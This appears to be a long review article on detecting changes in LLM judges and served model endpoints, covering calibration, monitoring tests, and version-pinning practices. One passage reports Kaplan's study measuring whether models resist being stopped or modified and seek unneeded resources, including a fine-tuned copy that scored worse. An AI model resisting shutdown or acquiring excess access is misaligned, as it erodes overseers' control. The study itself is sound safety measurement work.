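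The other failed hypothesis was that, if severity lowers kappa, correcting for it might change which judge agrees best with people. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on a random half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges with and without the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap amounted to .029 in kappa, and it would have had to exceed .107 to rule out chance.

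So nobody has shown that severity misleads people who choose a judge by kappa, but it still might, because the test could detect only very large reversals. The best and worst of the twelve judges differed by only .20 in kappa, so a reversal would have had to span more than half of the ranking to be detected.

The result also doesn't show whether the essays keep their order when the judge changes. The judges differed almost as much in which essays they scored highly as in how strictly they marked. Their overall severity varied with a standard deviation of about 64 points. After accounting for severity and random noise, their scores for particular essays still varied with a standard deviation of about 59.

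### What a hundred human scores can repair

Sunkavalli then tested some remedies that he had not registered in advance. The simplest uses 100 human-scored essays as an anchor set. Each version of the judge grades these essays, and the evaluator subtracts that version's average error on them from all its other scores.

He tried this on 200 random splits of the ENEM essays. For the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the correction reduced the false decline from 133 points to an average of 0.1. A school would calibrate only once, and a single calibration would be accurate to within 13 points in 95% of cases. An error of 13 points is small compared with the 133-point decline, but not with the 19-point difference between the two versions of Opus.

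Scores for individual essays improved much less. Across the panel, the typical error (root mean square) fell from 191 points to 160. Fitting a straight line instead of a constant brought it to 154, but that difference could be due to chance. A more flexible conversion did worse than either, at 178. More human scores would hardly help, since ten anchors already brought the error down to 167. The remaining error is disagreement between the judge and the human graders about particular essays, and some of it may be the human graders' fault.

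With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite misclassified 57% of all essays before calibration, and nearly all of these were essays it failed that should have passed. After calibration, it still misclassified 26%, wrongly failing 10% of all essays and wrongly passing 16%.

Some evidence also suggests that correcting scores by a single constant would leave errors for the best and weakest essays, even if it were right on average, because a judge's severity can depend on essay quality. The judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four English essay sets, harsher on weak essays in another, and showed no such pattern in the last.

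Detecting a change in the judge takes less work than correcting for it. Sunkavalli's monitor has the old and new versions grade the same 20 essays, then runs a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is larger than the scatter of the differences would explain. It needs no human scores because it compares the new version's grades only with the old version's. It raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time and had at least an 86% chance of catching each of the four larger shifts.

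Detecting the 19-point shift in Opus required about 100 essays. The score difference between two versions on a single essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. The average difference over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of roughly 11 to 23 points, which can easily hide a 19-point shift. Monitoring kappa on 20 essays would have caught the 133-point change in Sonnet 77% of the time, but it would not have shown whether scores had risen or fallen.

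### Human graders are not fixed either

Calibration treats the human scores as the standard. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested how stable people's judgements are over time. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but each researcher also rated one idea from a recent paper in their own field in both rounds. The researchers did not know that any idea would be repeated.

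On a scale from 0 to 10, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero, so the evidence for a general drift is weaker than the paper's title suggests. There is better evidence that individuals are inconsistent. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.59, using a measure that also penalises differences in level. One person's two ratings would have to differ by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person had changed their mind.

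Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the AI system's selection of ideas to the first round of ratings, and the average rating of its ideas then rose by 0.29. After subtracting each researcher's change on the repeated idea, they got −0.16 and concluded that the improvement had disappeared. The interval for that figure, from −0.77 to 0.45, includes both zero and 0.29, so the improvement may have been real.

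Random inconsistency in human scores mostly cancels out over an anchor set of 100 essays, but a change in the graders' overall standard would not. An evaluator who collects new human scores for every version of the judge could therefore mistake such a change for a change in the judge. Reusing one set of human scores for all versions avoids this.

### Picking the better answer

A judge that only compares two answers gives no marks, so it can't be harsh or lenient. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues studied mainly judges of this kind. In three of their four datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers, and in the fourth it gives a grade on a three-level scale. The researchers measured accuracy, the share of verdicts that match human ones.

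They replaced the judge step by step, moving up through four sizes of Qwen3, a family of downloadable models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and separately through four successive releases of the commercial model MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They tested each replacement on the three pairwise datasets, 18 tests in all, using only examples where one of the two judges was right and the other wrong.

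After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made a reliable difference. It raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and also improved results on votes from Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, the third pairwise dataset, the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest, scoring 76.9% against 77.9%.

No MiniMax release differed in accuracy from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points. This is the more relevant result for score series, because providers usually update a judge by putting out a new release, whereas evaluators tend to choose a model's size themselves. The small differences are encouraging, but two equally accurate releases can still give different verdicts, because the newer one may correct some of the older one's errors and make as many new ones.

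Some verdicts also depended on details that an evaluator might not think to record, such as the order of the answers. On LLMBar, MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped, and the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32%. If one year's evaluation always puts the new model's answer first and the next year's puts it second, the results could differ even if the judge stays the same.

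### Correct grades that disappear

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines how many individual verdicts change. Its judges grade how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. The human grades come from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. The researchers ran the same prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama.

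The newer versions were not consistently better. The worst case was the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini with the UMBRELA prompt, which asks directly for a grade. On the 2019 passages, exact matches with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. The correlation with human grades fell only from .61 to .56, so here too someone tracking only the correlation would have had little warning.

Over two years of data, GPT-4o Mini was right and GPT-5 Mini, the newer judge, was wrong on 28.0% of the passages. The paper calls this a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but exact matches fell by more than 20 points, so it must be a share of all grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly, and it corrected GPT-4o Mini's grades on far fewer.

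With a different prompt, the same update looked like an improvement. EXAM, a rubric-based method, has the judge rate how well a passage answers a list of questions, then converts the ratings into a grade. With EXAM, exact matches on the 2019 passages rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. An evaluator therefore could not have predicted how the update would change their own scores from a general claim that GPT-5 Mini was a better or worse judge.

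Some individual grades also got worse where the overall result improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it got 5.7% of the passages wrong that the older version had got right.

One of Yu and colleagues' comparisons matches Google's redirect of gemini-3.7-flash to version 3.8. With UMBRELA, version 3.8 lost 2.3% of the grades, the lowest figure they highlight. Exact matches rose by 1.6 points on the 2019 passages and fell by 0.4 points on the 2020 passages. Anyone who used the old name for this kind of grading would probably have seen little change in the average.

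Even the 2.3% may be partly noise. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash judge three times on the 2019 passages, and the share of exact matches had a standard deviation below 0.1 points. But they don't report how many individual grades changed between runs, and changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the total. They did not repeat the GPT runs, although noise is unlikely to explain a 20-point fall.

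### Editing the judge's instructions

Evaluators can also change the judge themselves by editing its prompt. Zhu gives an extreme example in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper. ChatGPT graded the same eight stored Gemini answers using three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third.

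The answers were supposed to have three sections. The judge failed all eight on this requirement with the first prompt and passed all eight with the other two. Eight answers are too few to show how much prompt edits usually matter, and so large a change suggests that at least one of the prompts was faulty. But people fix faulty prompts in the middle of a series, and Zhu notes that they often treat such edits as harmless tidying. Zhu recommends never pooling scores from different versions of a judge prompt.

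Larger studies have found smaller but still considerable effects. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendations, reports that changing the prompt or response format moved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 as a judge by about 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 and Gemini got materially worse with the same guidance. One of Li's two staged judge changes also kept the same model but gave it a stricter scoring prompt.

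Sunkavalli reworded the rubric without changing its meaning. Only 3 of the 55 pairs of judges switched which was stricter in Portuguese, while 12 pairs did in English. He also had eleven of the judges give 125 ENEM essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones. This changed a judge's severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points, about as much as the largest change of version in his study.

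## When a tracked score moves, was it chance, the model or the judge?

In those comparisons, the researchers knew the judge had changed because they had changed it themselves. An evaluator who sees a score move between two dates doesn't know whether either the model or the judge changed, because scores also move by chance. Testing one version twice shows how large those chance movements are.

### How far a score moves when nothing has changed

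In October 2026, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University built a safety test based on such repeats. His paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses two small downloadable models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so he knew which weights produced the answers.

The test has 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or access its task doesn't require) and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A language model wrote six paraphrases of each question, which makes 180 prompts per topic. A third topic has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. A judge sorts each reply into a category, such as accepting, accepting with conditions or refusing, and the score is the percentage of replies in the one category that Kaplan counts as aligned.

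Each of 40 models and variants answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between its two scores was zero. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Of the other two topics, one had a single such case and the other had none.

A test that never detected anything would pass this check too, so Kaplan also trained a copy of Qwen on subtly harmful medical advice. That copy scored 12 points lower on self-interest than a copy trained on correct advice.

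The noise between runs determines the smallest change that the test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error of the difference.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in Qwen when it reasoned before answering. Qwen then gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which left little room for variation. With reasoning switched off, Qwen was aligned about 85% of the time, and Llama, which has no reasoning phase, about 63%. In these two cases the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points, and for the harmful requests it was 11 to 23. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number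 of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Adding paraphrases of existing questions is no substitute for adding new ones, because a model tends to answer all versions of a question alike.

If the scores of 70 and 74 each had a standard error of 4.6 points, the high estimate given earlier, their difference would have a standard error of 6.5 points. The formula would then give a smallest detectable change of 18 points, well above the observed rise of 4. Running the test ten times each year would reduce that threshold to just under 6 points.

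The judge added little to the noise in Kaplan's test. When it scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. It accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. But this applies only to random errors by an unchanged judge, because repeating the test with the same judge can't show whether the next version will be stricter.

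Repeats can also miss some of the noise. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest change he could detect. Misread questions may explain some of this, because the differences were no longer significant when he excluded the affected replies. API customers can't choose their server, so two runs on one afternoon may understate the noise between runs a year apart. Repeats spread over several days would be safer. Kaplan did not test commercial models or updates by providers.

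A model can also change while its score stays almost the same. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice. The first copy scored 30 points lower on self-interest with reasoning switched off, but only about a point lower, well within the noise, with reasoning on. In an earlier trial, a fall of about 18 points on self-interest almost disappeared when scores were averaged over seven traits. He recommends reporting such results as a bound, for example that any change is probably smaller than 3 points under the settings tested.

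### Comparing two samples of answers

If a score moves further than chance can explain, something in the pipeline has changed. An evaluator can look for the change directly by testing the endpoint, meaning a model as served by a particular company. These tests don't involve grading, so they work equally well on the model being evaluated and on the judge.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of answers to the same prompts. One sample might come from an endpoint today and the other from the same endpoint a year ago, or from a trusted copy of the model. Even an unchanged model gives varying answers, so the test checks whether answers differ more between the samples than within them.

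To compare two answers to a prompt, the researchers line them up and count the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic, a form of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average matches within sample 1 + average matches within sample 2 − 2 × average matches between the samples.

Suppose two answers from last year match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two from this year also match at 20, and one from each year match at 17. The statistic is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To see whether 6 is unusually large, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two years many times and counts how often the statistic comes out at 6 or more.

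In simulations with 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as lower numerical precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. When the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, which is necessary if the models split text differently, the test caught every swap between unrelated models. It had about a 76% chance of detecting a swap between close relatives, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. This figure is more relevant to a score series because an update usually replaces a model with a close relative.

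In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. No audit cost more than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. These are differences between hosts and the original weights, not changes over time. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

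The test doesn't measure how much a change affects a score. On a set of programming problems, the size of the statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. A pass also doesn't prove much. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which uses the method on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that the test only checks for differences on the samples evaluated.

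Using the method on a score series also requires at least two answers to each prompt from each date, because it counts matches within each sample. An evaluator who saved only one answer per question last year can't apply it now.

### Watching one token

Checking an endpoint every hour in this way would be expensive. DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper check. A language model picks each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token in reply and record those log-probabilities.

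The values fluctuate even if the model is unchanged, because a server processes several customers' requests together and successive requests may run on different chips. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average the results. Their statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two samples and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. As in the previous test, shuffling the samples shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

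The comparison of methods used 290 altered versions, many only slightly changed, of five small models. The last column of the table gives the probability that a method's statistic is higher for an altered model than for the original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Tokens per test | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | Chance of ranking the altered model higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | about 220,000 | $332 | 0.878 |
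| Model Equality Testing with 25 prompts | about 49,000 | $146 | 0.670 |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 48 | $0.14 | 0.915 |

The confidence intervals for the first and third methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking log-probabilities is its lower price. The low figure for Model Equality Testing is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, because many of these alterations were much smaller than the ones they tested. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

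Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for over four months. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Most studies use staged swaps, but these suspected changes were in live services. No provider confirmed any of them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

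The sample is far larger than the five models in Facchini's five-week comparison, but the measure is different. It counts shifts in the probabilities of one token, and some of these shifts may not visibly affect answers. In one case, at the host Chutes, the tokens' text changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

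The average of 0.86 also doesn't apply to every provider. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The researchers saw none in 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year per endpoint. Their published series end in December 2025, so we can't tell from them whether gpt-4.1 changed between Facchini's runs of September 2025 and September 2026.

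The method works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did on September 24, 2025, when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. A test of the first token would miss a change that only makes answers end sooner. It could also miss a change in routing if the provider sends one-letter prompts to a different model from the one that handles real questions.

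### Near-ties and fixed probes

Where an API returns only text, a prompt with two almost equally likely first tokens can take the place of log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call such prompts border inputs. At a low temperature a model nearly always picks the likeliest token, so a tiny shift can turn an even split into a lopsided one. For two tokens, the probability of picking the first is

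1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where d is the first token's lead in the model's raw scores and T is the temperature. If T is 0.01 and d rises from 0 to 0.02, the probability rises from 50% to 88%. At a temperature of 1, it would rise only to 50.5%.

The researchers report that they easily found border inputs for most of the endpoints they tested. Their method performed about as well as the best methods that use log-probabilities, at one thirtieth the cost of existing alternatives.

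An even simpler check is to resend a few fixed prompts and compare the service's token counts with those recorded earlier. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) tested this by silently replacing GLM-5.3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini behind the same label. On five prompts, the counts matched the recorded ones before the switch. Afterwards, the differences ranged from −7 to 23 tokens. The check would miss a switch between models that count tokens the same way, as successive versions from one company may well do.

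Most of these tests also react to changes in hardware or serving software, which is a drawback when checking whether a reseller is supplying the right model. *KBF* (2026) is designed for that check. It compares models by what their knowledge does and doesn't cover, using each model's most probable answers, because serving changes alter those far less often. The more sensitive tests are better for tracking scores over time, since a serving change can move a score even if the weights stay the same.

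An evaluator could run such a test on both the model and the judge. If only the judge's endpoint had changed, the evaluator would naturally suspect the judge, though the test couldn't show that the change had affected its grades. If both had changed, the test wouldn't show which one had moved the score.

### Betting on human-scored anchors

Li addresses this problem for a company that continuously monitors its product with a judge. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a better one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30%. The main monitor combines the scores and raises an alarm if quality falls on any criterion in any topic.

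Li's solution is to mix in answers that the product can't affect. The steps are as follows.

1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside an anchor set of, say, 200 answers with human scores. The judge scores all of them, which gives its usual gap from the humans.
2. After every fifth product answer or so, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor.
3. A betting test tracks whether the judge's gap from the human scores has moved away from its usual value.
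4. If the main monitor or the betting test raises an alarm, a rule based on which came first, and by how much, decides whether to blame the product or the judge.

The human scores and the anchor answers never change, so a worse product can't alter the gap. Only a change in the judge can.

With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, let y be the judge's current score for an anchor and h the human one. Li converts the gap between them to the same scale:

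g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

A judge that agrees with the human gets 0.5, a harsher one less and a more lenient one more. Let q be the average of g over all the anchors before monitoring started. The test begins with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each re-scored anchor, multiplies it by

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

if the bet is that the judge has become harsher, or by 1 + λ(g − q) if the bet is that it has become more lenient. (Li's text describes the two directions the other way round, but this is what the formula implies.) The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier gaps and has an upper limit that keeps the stake from going negative.

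The table shows the bet on a harsher judge over four invented anchors. Here q is 0.5 and, for simplicity, λ stays at 1.

| Anchor | Human score | Judge's score | g | e | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.230 |

The judge was harsher than the humans on two anchors and more lenient on one, so the stake has grown a little. The opposite bet would have shrunk to 0.738. Four anchors are too few to prove anything, but the stake would keep growing if a shift lasted. If the judge became harsher by 0.15 on every anchor, each anchor would multiply the stake by 1.075, and the stake would pass 100 after 64 anchors.

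That is the alarm threshold when the judge scores five criteria. Li runs one bet in each direction for each of R criteria (which the paper calls rubrics) and raises an alarm when any stake reaches

2R / α,

where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. With five criteria and α = 0.1, the threshold is 10 / 0.1 = 100. With four it is 80.

The threshold works because every bet is fair if the judge hasn't changed. The average of g is then q, so the average of e is 1 and the stake stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With ten bets, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, even if the staff check the stakes after every anchor for as long as they like.

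The final step uses a guard window of W items. If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within W items after it, the verdict is "judge". If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors raise none by the end of the window, the verdict is "system", meaning the product. For example, if the main monitor raises an alarm at item 700 and the anchors raise one at item 900, the verdict is "judge" with a window of 300 items and "system" with a window of 50.

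### Detecting a swap and blaming the right part

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human scores: HelpSteer2, which has AI assistants' answers scored on five criteria, and TL;DR, which has summaries scored on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and Li ran every condition 60 times. The standard setting used 200 anchors and re-scored one of them after every fifth item.

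The staged swap replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Scores rose on eight of the nine criteria, by at most 0.072. The anchors detected the swap in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, typically around 500 items after it happened. (Another table in the paper gives 97% for HelpSteer2, probably because it excludes two alarms that came before the swap.)

This experiment tests detection but hardly tests attribution. The main monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall, so a more lenient judge couldn't have caused a false alarm about the product.

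In a harder test, the judge was still Gemini 3.1 Pro but had a stricter scoring prompt. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the main monitor. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. With a window of 50 items, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 on TL;DR.

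In half of these runs the product had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict, because nobody should trust a changed judge's scores for the product until the judge has been recalibrated. This is sensible, but a correct verdict can then leave a real decline in the product unreported.

When only the product got worse, the method correctly identified the decline in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly attributed the decline to the judge in two runs on each dataset and missed it in the rest.

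Li also tried what the paper calls standard industry practice, rerunning a z-test on the most recent anchor gaps after every new anchor. This raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the betting test. A z-test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm each time, so 27 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time. The problem arises when someone repeats the test and acts on the first alarm, so comparing two versions of a judge once, as in Sunkavalli's 20-essay check, avoids it.

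A better classical method, Page–Hinkley, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% after Li calibrated it on other unchanged streams. But it detected the swap to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

All these runs replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores would vary, which would make a shift harder to detect. q would also have to be estimated, but the guarantee against false alarms assumes that q is exact. If the estimate were slightly wrong, one of the bets would be slightly favourable even with an unchanged judge, and over a long enough series its stake could reach the threshold and cause a false alarm.

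### Too few anchors and outdated human scores

If the company re-scores too few anchors, the method can miss a change in the judge or, worse, attribute it to the product. Li showed this by lowering all the judge's scores by 0.25 and re-scoring one of only 50 anchors after every twentieth item. With a guard window of 50, the method returned the verdict "system" in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, although only the judge had changed.

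Both alarms depend on the same judge, so a change in the judge can set off either one first. For every twenty product answers, the main monitor gets about six scores from the judge, all of them now too low, while the betting test gets only one re-scored anchor. The main monitor therefore raised its alarm about 300 items before the anchors did, and by then the guard window had long closed. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring after every fifth item, the anchors' typical delay on HelpSteer2 fell from 420 items to 120, and the method no longer attributed the drop to the product in any of the 60 runs.

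A small change in the judge goes unnoticed if there are too few anchors. With one re-scoring per twenty items, only 45 anchors follow the change before the stream ends. A shift of 0.07 moves g by 0.035. If q is near 0.5, the largest possible bet is about 2, so each anchor multiplies the stake by about 1.07. After 45 anchors the stake would be around 21, far below the threshold of 100. In Li's runs with this setting, the test detected the swap to Gemini 3.5 Flash only 7% of the time.

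More anchors require more judge calls. At the standard setting, the whole system cost about 64% as much as having the better judge score every answer, and the anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of that. A wider guard window costs nothing extra, but staff have to wait longer before they can blame the product. More anchors would not help much if the judge changed only on certain topics, such as programming, because Li pools the anchors from all topics.

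The method also assumes that the human scores still reflect what people want. If people come to prefer shorter answers and the provider updates the judge to match, the anchors will raise an alarm because the judge has changed, even though it now agrees better with people's preferences. If preferences change but the judge stays the same, the anchors will raise no alarm, even though the judge has become a worse guide to what people want.

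Li recommends periodically having people re-score the anchors and then measuring a new baseline. This updates the standard but breaks the comparison with earlier scores, because the new baseline includes any change in the judge that the test had not yet detected. First re-scoring the anchors with the current judge and comparing the result with the old human scores would at least measure that change.

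## What does pinning a version hold fixed?

Besides detecting changes, evaluators can try to prevent them, usually by pinning, which means requesting a specific snapshot instead of an alias and recording which one they used.

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a served model can drift. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, or redirects requests to another model. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind the name but serves it differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. Pinning defends against product drift but can't prevent version drift, because the provider still runs the system around the pinned snapshot.

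### Aliases and snapshots

A request for an alias goes to whichever snapshot the alias points to at that moment, while a request for a specific snapshot should reach the same version for as long as the provider offers it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's most capable model, says that snapshots lock in one version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Its list of snapshots and aliases has one entry, gpt-6-astra. OpenAI calls this the default snapshot, which suggests that it is fixed, but the name contains no date, and the page doesn't say what would happen to it if OpenAI revised the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* also lists no dated version, only gpt-5.6-sol, and says that gpt-5.6 is an alias for it.

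OpenAI openly changes which model the name chat-latest points to. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four new snapshots behind it between May 28 and October 7 but gives no identifier for any of them. The description of the alias also changed, from the latest of ChatGPT's "Instant" models in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers by August.

The history of an alias can be hard to reconstruct. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. One reply listed the snapshot each alias pointed to at the time, but not when the alias had switched to it.

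Anthropic has changed its naming system, so a name without a date may be an alias or a snapshot. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, snapshot names include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest snapshot. Anthropic has said that it typically moves such aliases within a week of a new release, so the release date doesn't show which snapshot answered a test run during that week. From the 4.6 generation on, snapshot names have no date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that a name like claude-sonnet-4-6 points to the latest version. Even Abraham and Bucknall's survey, which explains the new rule correctly in one part, gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in another.

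Google makes a weaker promise, saying that its "stable" names, such as gemini-3.5-flash, point to specific models that "usually don't change". An alias such as gemini-flash-latest switches to every new release, including previews and experimental models, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email. On Google Cloud, the company's hosting service, auto-updated aliases instead always point to the latest stable model. An evaluator who switched services could therefore get a different model from a similar alias on the same day.

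The same snapshot can also have several names. Claude Haiku 4.5 is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on Anthropic's API and claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud. Amazon Bedrock adds a prefix and a suffix to Anthropic's names, while a second Amazon service, Claude Platform on AWS, uses them unchanged, according to AWS's *Available models*.

In its current API reference, OpenAI advises customers to pin a version and also to run their own evaluations. A post in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes OpenAI's 2023 explanation that a new model can improve on most measures and still get worse at some tasks.

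### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published the most systematic check of these practices, the Silent Updates Scorecard, in August 2026. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

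The 29 questions for the nine providers cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement policies, the link between safety evaluations and served versions, reproducibility, and whether outsiders can monitor the models. The hosts have four separate questions. One person scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source, a date and a quotation for each score. A co-author later checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the providers independently, so we can't tell from the study how often two raters would disagree. Where no provider met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero.

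| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot tested in its safety report | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served system is the one it evaluated | 0 |

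The count drops from nine to five because a provider got credit for a pinnable identifier only if it documented that the identifier stays fixed, and a version number in the name didn't count as documentation.

The total scores are less informative for this purpose because they combine very different things, such as notice periods and machine-readable changelogs. They ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37. Cohere scored 22 points but had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because two questions apply only to companies with a chatbot.

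GPT-5 shows why so few providers pass the last two tests. OpenAI's safety report gives results for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't say which dated snapshot produced which results. Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even this a partial success. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the tests used the final released version, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

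The zero in the last row applies to Anthropic too. To verify the link, an outsider would need evidence that the weights, system prompt and safety classifiers behind an API reply match those used in the evaluation. The only evidence in the reply is a model name supplied by the provider. Evaluators who keep their own series of scores have a slightly easier problem, because they need to know only whether this year's system is the same as last year's, not whether it is the one the provider tested. But they would need the same kind of evidence, and no provider supplies it.

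Contracts may also discourage outsiders from checking. Abraham and Bucknall count six providers whose terms restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's do so explicitly. The other five forbid customers to use the service to compete with the provider, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, and academic researchers regularly publish tests of all five companies' models, so the count overstates how much these terms restrict evaluation in practice.

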